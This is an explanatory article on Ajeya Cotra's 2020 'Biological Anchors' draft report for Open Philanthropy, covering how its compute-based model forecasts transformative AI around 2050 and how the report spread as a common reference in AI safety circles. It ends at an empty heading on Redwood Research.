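# The Biological Anchors Report and Its Use as a Common Reference for AI Timelines

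## What the report was and who published it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, on when artificial intelligence might change the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. The report and the model in it are both usually called "Bio Anchors".

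Cotra (2020) made the report public informally, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post published on September 18, 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people interested in AI safety write. In a reply to the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and said that all discussion of it should begin with Cotra's framework. He did not accept her numbers, because he thought the necessary computation was probably much lower than she had estimated. Many others came to start from the same unfinished draft, though not necessarily for the same reasons. Kokotajlo had evidently worked through the model, but a reader could also adopt a date near 2050 simply because an analyst at a very large funder had arrived at it.

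### The foundation

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for causes including malaria vaccines and housing policy. It had funded work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, since 2015.

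The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (February 2022) that the foundation had $20 billion and "probably the majority of money in the field" of AI safety. He made this rough judgment seventeen months after the report came out and did not tally any grants, but it gives an idea of the foundation's position. Where one funder supplies most of the money, many of the people best placed to use or criticise a forecast by its staff will be receiving its money or hoping to. In 2021 Cotra mentioned one of the foundation's grantees, a researcher who was collecting data on how fast algorithms improve, which her model depends on.

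### Why a funder wanted a date

The foundation had adopted a rough AI timeline four years before Cotra's report. In May 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident in that estimate, but highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, also from 2016, he wrote that if the chance were negligible, he would still work on AI but give it a lower priority.

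Outsiders could not easily check Karnofsky's reasons. He thought that the experts in existing surveys had mostly answered off the cuff. He also learned little from estimates of when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a brain, since these had little bearing on what AI would be able to do. He relied instead on many undocumented conversations, above all with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three fairly junior researchers who were also close friends. A funder that had based a priority on a probability had good reason to want a derivation that other people could inspect.

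Cotra had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and in 2024 she began leading the foundation's grantmaking in technical AI safety. Before the report, she built other quantitative models to guide the foundation's spending, including one that estimated how much good its last dollar would do, which sets a minimum standard for every earlier grant.

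In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, she explained how the date affected the foundation's decisions. The foundation most needed to know whether somebody could make a compelling case that the technology had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within ten to twenty years. If so, it should put more money into AI relative to other causes. It could also be "opinionated" in spending that money, because it would have a fair chance of already knowing which institutions would build the technology and what kind of model they would train. A good case would also help it persuade others to work on the problem.

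Cotra found a plausible case for timelines shorter than thirty years, which the foundation had already been provisionally betting on. She thought that if she had not, the foundation would have turned towards slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and education in careful reasoning that takes a generation to take effect. It would have had less reason to talk to current doctoral students in machine learning and more reason to talk to people whose children might become AI researchers.

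### What the forecast is about

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a given level of AI arrives. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by the end of this century. People often quote only a timeline's median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Cotra told Filan that she was most confident in the median, but that she and her colleagues at the foundation cared more about the early end of the distribution.

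The report is about transformative AI, or TAI, a term Karnofsky introduced in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance, or if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's employment or wages at about the cost of human workers. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they drove such a transition themselves. The definition doesn't require consciousness, or even the full range of human abilities.

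Cotra made the idea narrower and easier to measure by limiting it to software and defining it by its effect on economic growth. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, so the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate tenfold. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year. TAI is therefore software that would raise growth to between 20 and 30% a year if people used it wherever that was profitable. At 20%, an economy doubles in just under four years. In the interview, Cotra described the doubling time falling from about 25 years to two and a half.

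This is a very high bar. Cotra noted in the report that most economists would consider growth of even 6% a year implausible for this century. Many people took the term to mean something milder, so Open Philanthropy published a short note to correct them. The note charts six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the Industrial Revolution had a far larger effect on them than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. An AI system could be enormously profitable and still fall far short of Cotra's test. The date in the test is when the software arrives, and the growth would follow over the next few years.

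Cotra measured the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.) Because the amounts in the report vary so widely, she used orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Alexander gave the example of a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10^17 FLOP per second. It would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^30 FLOP, and a thousand times as long to perform 10^33, which is three orders of magnitude more. Cotra's estimate of how much computation TAI would take spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

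Several of her colleagues wrote reports on related questions at about the same time. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report supplied one of her inputs. He used four methods to estimate how much computation would match a human brain and concluded that the answer was probably between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15 as her central value and told Filan that no other number in the model mattered more. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" left out the technology itself. As Cotra described it, he asked what you would expect if you had gone into a cave in 1950, when AI research was starting, and knew only how much effort people had since put into it and that they had not yet succeeded. David Roodman fitted a curve to thousands of years of economic history and found that accelerating growth matches the long record well, but not the last hundred years. In a second 2021 report,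 Davidson asked whether AI could make growth ten times faster than the roughly 2% rich countries have had since 1900, and found it plausible by 2100, according to Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI. Cotra used the work on priors and on growth as sanity checks, and said that a large divergence from her own result would have worried her. These checks were loose, and in a December 2025 discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some non-public knowledge of the foundation recalled that only Bio Anchors had given a median about thirty years away.

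### A draft in a shared folder

Cotra put the report online in September 2020 as a Google Drive folder. She split the main text, 169 pages by Alexander's count, into four documents so that it would load faster. The folder also held appendices, a notebook of Python code that ran the model, and spreadsheets in which readers could replace her assumptions with their own and see how the forecast date changed. The organisation Ought had also connected its forecasting tool, Elicit, to the model, so that users could look up the values other people had chosen. These materials made it easy to keep the framework while changing the numbers, as Kokotajlo did.

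Cotra asked the forum for feedback and warned that the report might well contain errors. She had focused on the structure of the argument, and many of the specific estimates were still changing. She had written most of the text before July and had not fully incorporated the comments she had received since. She also asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view".

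Cotra repeated the request in the report's header, where she also explained why the foundation was making an unfinished text public. It wanted to get feedback, let people outside the foundation build on the work, and inform other people's thinking in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. News of the report spread slowly at first. *Draft report on AI timelines* appeared on the movement's forum only in December 2020, when a reader who had come across it late copied it there with Cotra's permission.

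According to the report's header, the project grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, though Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own. Amodei was also one of the three friends Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, so Bio Anchors, though a far more explicit argument than Karnofsky's, was not an entirely independent check on it.

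No final version followed. When Filan asked Cotra in 2021 whether she would ever finish the report, she said she was really not sure. She had worked on it for so long that she was sick of it, and putting it on the foundation's website as the foundation's view would have required more changes and consultation than seemed worthwhile. Some people she respected also worried that a polished, official-looking report would be an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. Somebody in the technology industry might tweet it, which might draw more investment into making AI more powerful. Cotra only partly shared this worry.

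In June 2022 the research group Epoch AI published *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to what was still a "draft report". The foundation's October 2024 list includes the 2020 text, links separately to a 2022 post in which Cotra explained how her predictions had changed, and mentions no later edition. The nearest thing to a second edition is a model that Davidson published in 2023, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes as an updated version. But Davidson was mainly asking how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

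The foundation never adopted an institutional view either. Cotra's "yet" in 2020 suggested that it might, but in 2024 the foundation wrote that it had no such view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed. Despite these disclaimers, the draft was a roughly accurate guide in 2021 to what the foundation, the field's main funder, expected. In August 2021 Karnofsky, who was still helping to lead the foundation, summarised the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog, Cold Takes. He called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. The commenter of December 2025 likewise thought it reasonable to ascribe a median of about thirty years to the foundation around 2020, but recalled no campaign to promote that belief.

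## How the model turns computing power into a date

Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a single "transformative model", a neural network so capable that many copies of it, put to work across the economy, would amount to transformative AI (TAI). She told Filan that this was a stand-in for the wider question of when TAI would arrive by any route. TAI could come sooner if several specialised models together did what no single model could yet do, or later if developers could pay for the computation but lacked suitable data.

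The narrower question has four inputs: the computation that training would take with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computation, and the amount someone is willing to spend. Training becomes affordable in the first year in which

S × P ≥ R

where S is the largest budget in dollars that anyone will commit to one training run, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and R is the number of FLOP that training requires that year. Over time S and P rise and R falls.

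Cotra gave S, P and the rate of algorithmic progress a single value for each year. She used a probability distribution only for the 2020 requirement, which she built by simulation, drawing the uncertain quantities at random many times. Algorithmic progress shifts this distribution downwards over time. The chance of TAI by a given year is the share of the shifted distribution that falls within the amount of computation the largest budget can buy.

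### The computation needed with 2020 methods

The biological anchors all belong to this first input. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra took a total amount of computation straight from biology. For the other four, she took only the size of the model from biology and worked out the cost of training it from experience with existing neural networks. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of adjusting them in response to data. Cotra estimated the cost as

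training FLOP = F × H × K × N^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person can in one second, such as three or four words when reading. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether one attempt at the task went well. N is the number of parameters. The last part, K × N^α, is the number of attempts, or data points, that training takes. Cotra drew it mainly from a 2020 study of language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. In her central case, K is about 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

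Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10^10 one-hour attempts, or roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model with so little commercial value.

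For a transformative model she set F at 10^16, ten times her central figure for the brain. She told Filan that such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower F by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be worse than nature's, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. Cameras have fewer effective pixels than eyes and cost more to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make.

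Cotra then assumed that the model would have about the same ratio of parameters to computation as existing networks. That gave her 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. By the formula, such a model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or two per parameter, and training it takes about 6 × 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon length. The medians from her simulation are two to twenty times lower than these central values imply, which is a small gap on a scale of 22 orders of magnitude.

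### Short, medium and long horizons

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, whereas a model playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it learns whether it won. In the extreme case of natural selection, an animal lives for years before the outcome, whether it reproduced, is known. Cotra divided the range into three anchors, each spanning three orders of magnitude:

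- **Short horizon:** one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- **Medium horizon:** 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours.
- **Long horizon:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year.

The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took in about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would meet situations that its training data did not cover. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so they would probably have to train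 a model to learn well. Natural selection produced that ability in animals over generations that each lasted months or years, and it might take a comparable amount of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

She also saw several ways around this. People can reward a model immediately for steps they expect to help later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A long decision can be a chain of short reasoning steps, each of which a model could learn separately. Some skills learned on small problems carry over to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts twenty. It still beat human players because its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

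A real task would probably mix short and long horizons, and Cotra found that the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra at first leaned towards thinking that long-horizon training would account for most of the training computation, but she ended up very uncertain.

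Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight, 30%, because she expected training shortcuts to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days. The short-horizon anchor got 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation. The long-horizon anchor got 15%, and she regarded it as a cautious "naive default" because it assumes no shortcuts.

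### Genome, lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and the long horizon but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that natural selection produced a compact set of instructions for growing a brain, and researchers might find something equally compact. With so few parameters, training needs far less data, and the median requirement is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

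Cotra was sceptical that a model with only a genome's worth of parameters would be enough, because it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while existing networks perform between one and a hundred. She also considered mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the idea were right, a mouse-like model that learned new games would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had produced one despite various attempts. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons, and gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

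The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, because neural networks need far more experience than people do and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. That gives 10^27 FLOP, which she later raised to 10^28. She gave this anchor a weight of 5%.

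For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. She multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by an average population of 10^21 creatures, each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second, as a nematode worm might, and got 10^41 FLOP. Humans hardly affect the total, since even today's seven billion people together perform slightly less computation than the world's nematodes. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%, and she had spent less time on it than on any other.

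### The cheap end and the 10% left over

Some of these distributions, especially the lifetime anchor's, gave a real chance to amounts of computation that companies could already buy. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10^23 FLOP for roughly $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model cost so little, some company would already have trained one, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and about 30% of the lifetime distribution, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP.

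The adjustment noticeably affects the forecast. Cotra told Filan that if she had much less faith in efficient markets and expected sudden progress, her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten. People who expected TAI within about five years objected that she was close to ruling out their view in advance.

The six weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low for 2020 methods. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than all the world's animals would have performed in one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. Researchers could also avoid some of evolution's waste, such as its enormous populations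 and its noisy signals about which animals were fittest.

In the timeline calculation, Cotra assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if all the anchors are too low. To allow for breakthroughs, she let the probability that all the anchors are too low fall from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, and divided the difference among the six anchors in proportion to their weights.

### Algorithmic progress

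The 2020 requirement then falls as algorithms improve. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, a model from 2012. The best model from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation needed for that performance had halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, and did not examine it in detail because most of it predated modern neural networks. Christiano, who knew the study, thought it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

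Cotra assumed that the computing power needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three and a half years, a slower rate than for simple, well-defined tests such as recognising images. Researchers can work directly on reducing the computing power such tests require, but they could not do this for a transformative model because nobody had ever trained one. Progress might also take separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra expected many readers to change her figures.

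"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, adding that she had spent the least time on this one of the model's four main components. She also limited how far each anchor's computing requirement could fall. Anchors with lower requirements got less room for improvement, on the theory that they were already closer to the best possible. She told Filan that she had "basically made up" these limits.

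The table gives her assumptions for each anchor. The last column is the median requirement she expected by 2100, when progress would have nearly or entirely stopped.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Floor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
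| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 10^36 |
| All anchors too low | none given | 10% | none | none |

Cotra chose the weights largely by judgment, and told Filan that this was the most subjective part of the exercise. When she gave all six anchors equal weight as a check, the median hardly moved, but the probability of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

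### Price and spending

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, a figure Cotra considered optimistic even for a well-run project. She assumed the price would halve every two and a half years. According to Astral Codex Ten, halving had recently taken three to four years, but she had heard good things about forthcoming chips and expected a return to the faster long-term trend. She told Filan that computation had become cheaper by 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and guessed that it would become cheaper by another six over the next 80.

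Spending starts much lower than the sums the anchors imply. Cotra started with AlphaStar's $1 million training budget and extended the recent growth in budgets to reach $1 billion in 2025. After that she slowed the growth to a doubling every two years, according to Astral Codex Ten and Epoch AI, though in the interview with Filan she said two and a half. She capped spending at 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which used about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

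These budgets assume that investors see a good chance, but no guarantee, of getting an extraordinary AI system for their money. Some readers told Cotra that the eventual sum, nearly a trillion dollars, was absurdly high, while others said it was far less than TAI would be worth. She thought a better estimate would examine how much of the profit a company could keep and how much it could borrow.

### The medium-horizon anchor by hand

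For example, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, has a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020. The requirement halves every two years, so after ten halvings it has fallen about a thousandfold and reaches its floor of 3 × 10^31 FLOP near 2040.

In 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so the largest budget, $1 billion, buys 4 × 10^26. The requirement that year is about 13 million times larger. From then on, the FLOP that the largest budget can buy grows by about 87% a year, because spending doubles every two years and the price per FLOP halves every two and a half.

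| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | $407 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

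The lines cross in 2044. By then the budget has reached its limit, which grows 3% a year, from about $200 billion in 2020 to about $400 billion in 2044. If spending doubles every two and a half years instead, the lines cross about two years later. Cotra's own curves would cross somewhat later still, because in her spreadsheet prices and algorithms approach their limits gradually, while this calculation assumes they improve at full speed until they reach those limits.

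The crossing marks the year when a developer could afford the anchor's median requirement. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, the money then has a 50% chance of being enough, so the anchor adds half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the total probability for that year.

By the same arithmetic, the crossing comes in about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2043 for the genome and 2063 for the long horizon. Changing only the horizon length from short to long therefore delays the date by about 27 years. Developers could not afford the evolution anchor's median until the late 2070s, if at all this century. The combined median is later than 2044 because 35% of the weight is on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low.

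### The result and Cotra's own view

With all the anchors combined, the probability of TAI reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Epoch AI puts it at 78% by 2100.

These figures come from Cotra's best-guess inputs. She also published a conservative set and an aggressive one. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of the forecasts Karnofsky relied on, points out that the results differ widely. The chance of TAI by 2036 is 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with the best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. By 2100, it is 60%, 80% and 90%, respectively. The median date with the conservative inputs is 2090, forty years later than with the best guesses.

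During the interview with Filan, Cotra changed inputs in her spreadsheet and read out the results. With no algorithmic progress, the chance of TAI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 to 60%. When she set spending to double every year, the 2036 figure rose only to 25%. Increasing the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion raised the chance of TAI within five years from 3% to 10%.

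Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs at once. He dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five equal weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, slowed the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress so that the computing power needed halves every year and a half. These changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, but they partly cancelled each other out, so the small shift is weak evidence that the date is robust. An error in a single growth rate would not be offset in this way, and algorithmic progress since 2020 has been much faster than Cotra assumed.

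Cotra told Filan that the spreadsheet gave a median of 2053, which she rounded to about 2050, and that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's because the model might be wrong. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overestimated the chance of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She thought it underestimated the chance in later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She told Filan she was uncertain "between 10 years and 80 years", and said that people should remain very uncertain even after reading the report.

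## How the report spread and what grantees used it for

Cotra had asked people not to share her graphs on social media, but they could still link to her post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Under the post, LessWrong lists later posts and comments that link to it, from both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. By the end of July 2026 the list had 197 entries: 16 from the last months of 2020, 61 from 2021, 53 from 2022, 35 from 2023 and only 32 from the two and a half years after that.

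This count is a crude measure of influence. Writers often published the same post on both forums, so it was counted twice, and the count misses anyone who linked directly to the Google Drive folder. Many of the entries attack the report, and others mention it while discussing genetic engineering or the moral worth of bees. Still, two thirds of the links come from before 2023, so the report was already a common reference when ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the future of AI to wide public attention.

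### Newsletters, podcasts and reading lists

The first links to the report appeared in routine forum posts, one in a monthly forecasting newsletter on October 1, 2020, and another two days later in a comment on career advice for people in the Philippines who wanted to work on AI safety. On October 14, the report took up all of issue 121 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shah explained the argument step by step, so a reader could learn how the model worked without opening the report. By 2022 there was what Alexander called a "small cottage industry" of such summaries, and he drew on Shah's for his own.

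Shah also made his own forecast with Cotra's spreadsheet. He changed a few inputs and adopted the result, a median of about 2055, as his timeline. He said this was rare for him, because he normally used quantitative models only to inform his intuitions.

He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that the usual relation between parameters and data would hold for such a compact model. He raised the weight of the short horizon from 20% to 30% and of the medium horizon from 30% to 40%, and cut the long horizon from 15% to 10%. He argued that even scientific research should not need a very long horizon. A scientist who takes a year of 40-hour weeks to produce the equivalent of one data point spends 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, which is near the bottom of a range that runs up to a billion.

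Giving more weight to shorter horizons brings the date forward, but Shah's other changes pushed it back. He thought Cotra's spending figures were closer to an upper limit than a prediction. A $1 billion training run in 2025 implied a project costing about $10 billion, or about 10% of what Google would spend on research and development over four years. He also expected delays while developers made the model reliable enough to sell, and perhaps a public backlash. His median was only three years later than the model's 2052, largely because his changes moved the date in opposite directions, as Alexander's later did.

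Shah kept using the framework to interpret new research. A later issue of the Alignment Newsletter discussed evidence that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Under the older rule, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. If you extrapolate from past progress, the new finding shortens timelines, because the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model. But Bio Anchors sets the model's size by reference to the brain, so needing more data for a given size means needing more computation. Changing only that input moves the forecast date later.

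A fair part of the report's apparent spread comes from the steady attention it got in Shah's newsletter, whose issues contain 11 of the 61 links from 2021.

Cotra also explained the work herself. In January 2021 she appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI) was one of several topics. The others included the simulation argument and the difficulty of reaching other solar systems, according to a forum post about the episode, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Eevee, 2021). The interview with Filan, which followed on May 28, was mainly about the report and went much deeper, but a recording problem ruined the audio, so Filan could publish only a transcript.

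Between the two interviews, Cotra took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. On January 29, little more than four months after the draft came out, Kokotajlo wrote in Cotra's *AMA* (2021) that when people asked him to explain his timelines he answered, "It's like Ajeya's, except..." He then asked how much good more timelines research would do if he could convince "everyone" to move their median from 2050 to 2032. He was using "everyone" loosely, but he evidently took 2050 to be the prevailing view among the people he wanted to persuade. Some of them may have held a similar view before Cotra wrote, so they did not necessarily get it from her.

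Newcomers found the report through reading lists and teaching material. A "More to explore" list on emerging technologies linked to it on January 1, 2021, and introductory texts under the title "AI Safety 101" also linked to it in December 2023 and March 2024. When 80,000 Hours later interviewed Cotra again, the host called her "very influential in AI circles", though he credited her work on evaluating AI capabilities and on possible threats as well as her timelines.

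### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 31, 2021. It was one of four posts that summarized hundreds of pages of technical reports for people with no background in AI. He wrote that training a brain-sized model to do the hardest things people do would cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

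To make the model easier to follow, he replaced horizon length with the cost of one "try" at a task. A try at recognising a cat takes a second, while a try at writing a scientific paper takes months, and a model needs an enormous number of tries. He noted that some long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a model that can write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step. Technical reviewers had told him this was the most contentious part of the analysis. He mostly left out the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors.

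Karnofsky also changed what the date referred to. Cotra had defined TAI by its effect on economic growth, while he wrote about PASTA, his term for AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system might well cause the growth Cotra described, but a reader who remembered only "around 2050" could easily take it as the date for either event, or for some looser idea of human-level AI.

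In a companion post, Karnofsky said his best guesses were similar to Bio Anchors', partly because he preferred to err on the conservative side. A reader objected that for anyone trying to prepare, the conservative assumption is an early date, because it leaves less time. Karnofsky replied that by "conservative" he meant staying close to conventional wisdom, and that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to raise the priority of a new problem. This rule is defensible for setting priorities, but it makes his agreement with Cotra's dates somewhat weaker evidence that they were right.

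Another reader complained that Karnofsky had implied that TAI required only computing power. Bio Anchors assumes only that computing power is the bottleneck, since a company that can spend billions of dollars on one training run can probably also pay for the researchers and the data. Karnofsky accepted that his wording was confusing and corrected it on his blog. He left the forum copy unchanged because editing it could cause formatting errors, so people who read the summary there continued to see the original wording.

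### Kokotajlo's case for starting here

During LessWrong's review of its posts from 2020, which ended in February 2022, Kokotajlo argued that all discussion of timelines should begin with Cotra's framework. In a reply to *Draft report on AI timelines*, he wrote that when people asked him about timelines, he first asked whether they had read the report. He explained the framework to those who had not, and told those who had why he thought training would take less computation than Cotra estimated and why the requirement might fall faster. He also wanted to use the model to forecast the point of no return, an event before TAI after which people could do little to change how advanced AI turned out.

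Kokotajlo thought that Cotra had built the AI equivalent of a climate model. He considered an actual model of the climate a better way to forecast it than extending a line through past temperatures, listing things that might push temperatures up or down, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials.

Kokotajlo also thought that people overestimated how much the model assumed. Someone who believes that data, rather than computation, will hold AI back can put more probability on very high requirements for 2020 and replace Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with their own guess at how fast data collection will improve. This makes the model harder to use and its results less interesting, but it still works. Kokotajlo therefore thought it was a mistake to average Bio Anchors with other forecasts. If someone got one date from Cotra's model and another from the long-run growth of the world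 economy, he thought they should add whatever they believed Cotra's model was missing and use the resulting date.

If the model can accommodate nearly any belief about AI, then agreeing to use it commits nobody to a date. The date comes from the inputs, and Cotra chose the most important of those largely by judgment. Kokotajlo's data example also fits the model less well than he suggested. If data is the real limit, a fall in the price of computing should hardly matter, yet in the adapted model it still brings the date forward. His argument works better as a case for a shared vocabulary. Two people who disagree by twenty years can use the framework to find out whether they differ over horizon length or algorithmic progress, which is useful even if both reject Cotra's 2050 estimate.

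Karnofsky had made the same comparison with climate models in August 2021 but drawn a more cautious conclusion. He pointed out that many experts had worked on climate models for decades, while the Bio Anchors method had hardly any history. He still thought the method was the best available way to get a best guess.

LessWrong's voters shared Kokotajlo's high opinion of the report as a piece of thinking. Users nominated 400 posts from 2020, and the 121 that received a review went on to the final vote. In that vote, 211 users cast 2,877 votes on which posts had made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), the report came first among users with at least 1,000 karma, the points people earn when others vote for their writing. It had a very large lead among members of the Alignment Forum, a connected site for specialists. Among all users,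 the clear winner was microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid. A vote for the report did not imply agreement with its forecast date for TAI, which Kokotajlo himself expected much sooner.

### Redwood Research

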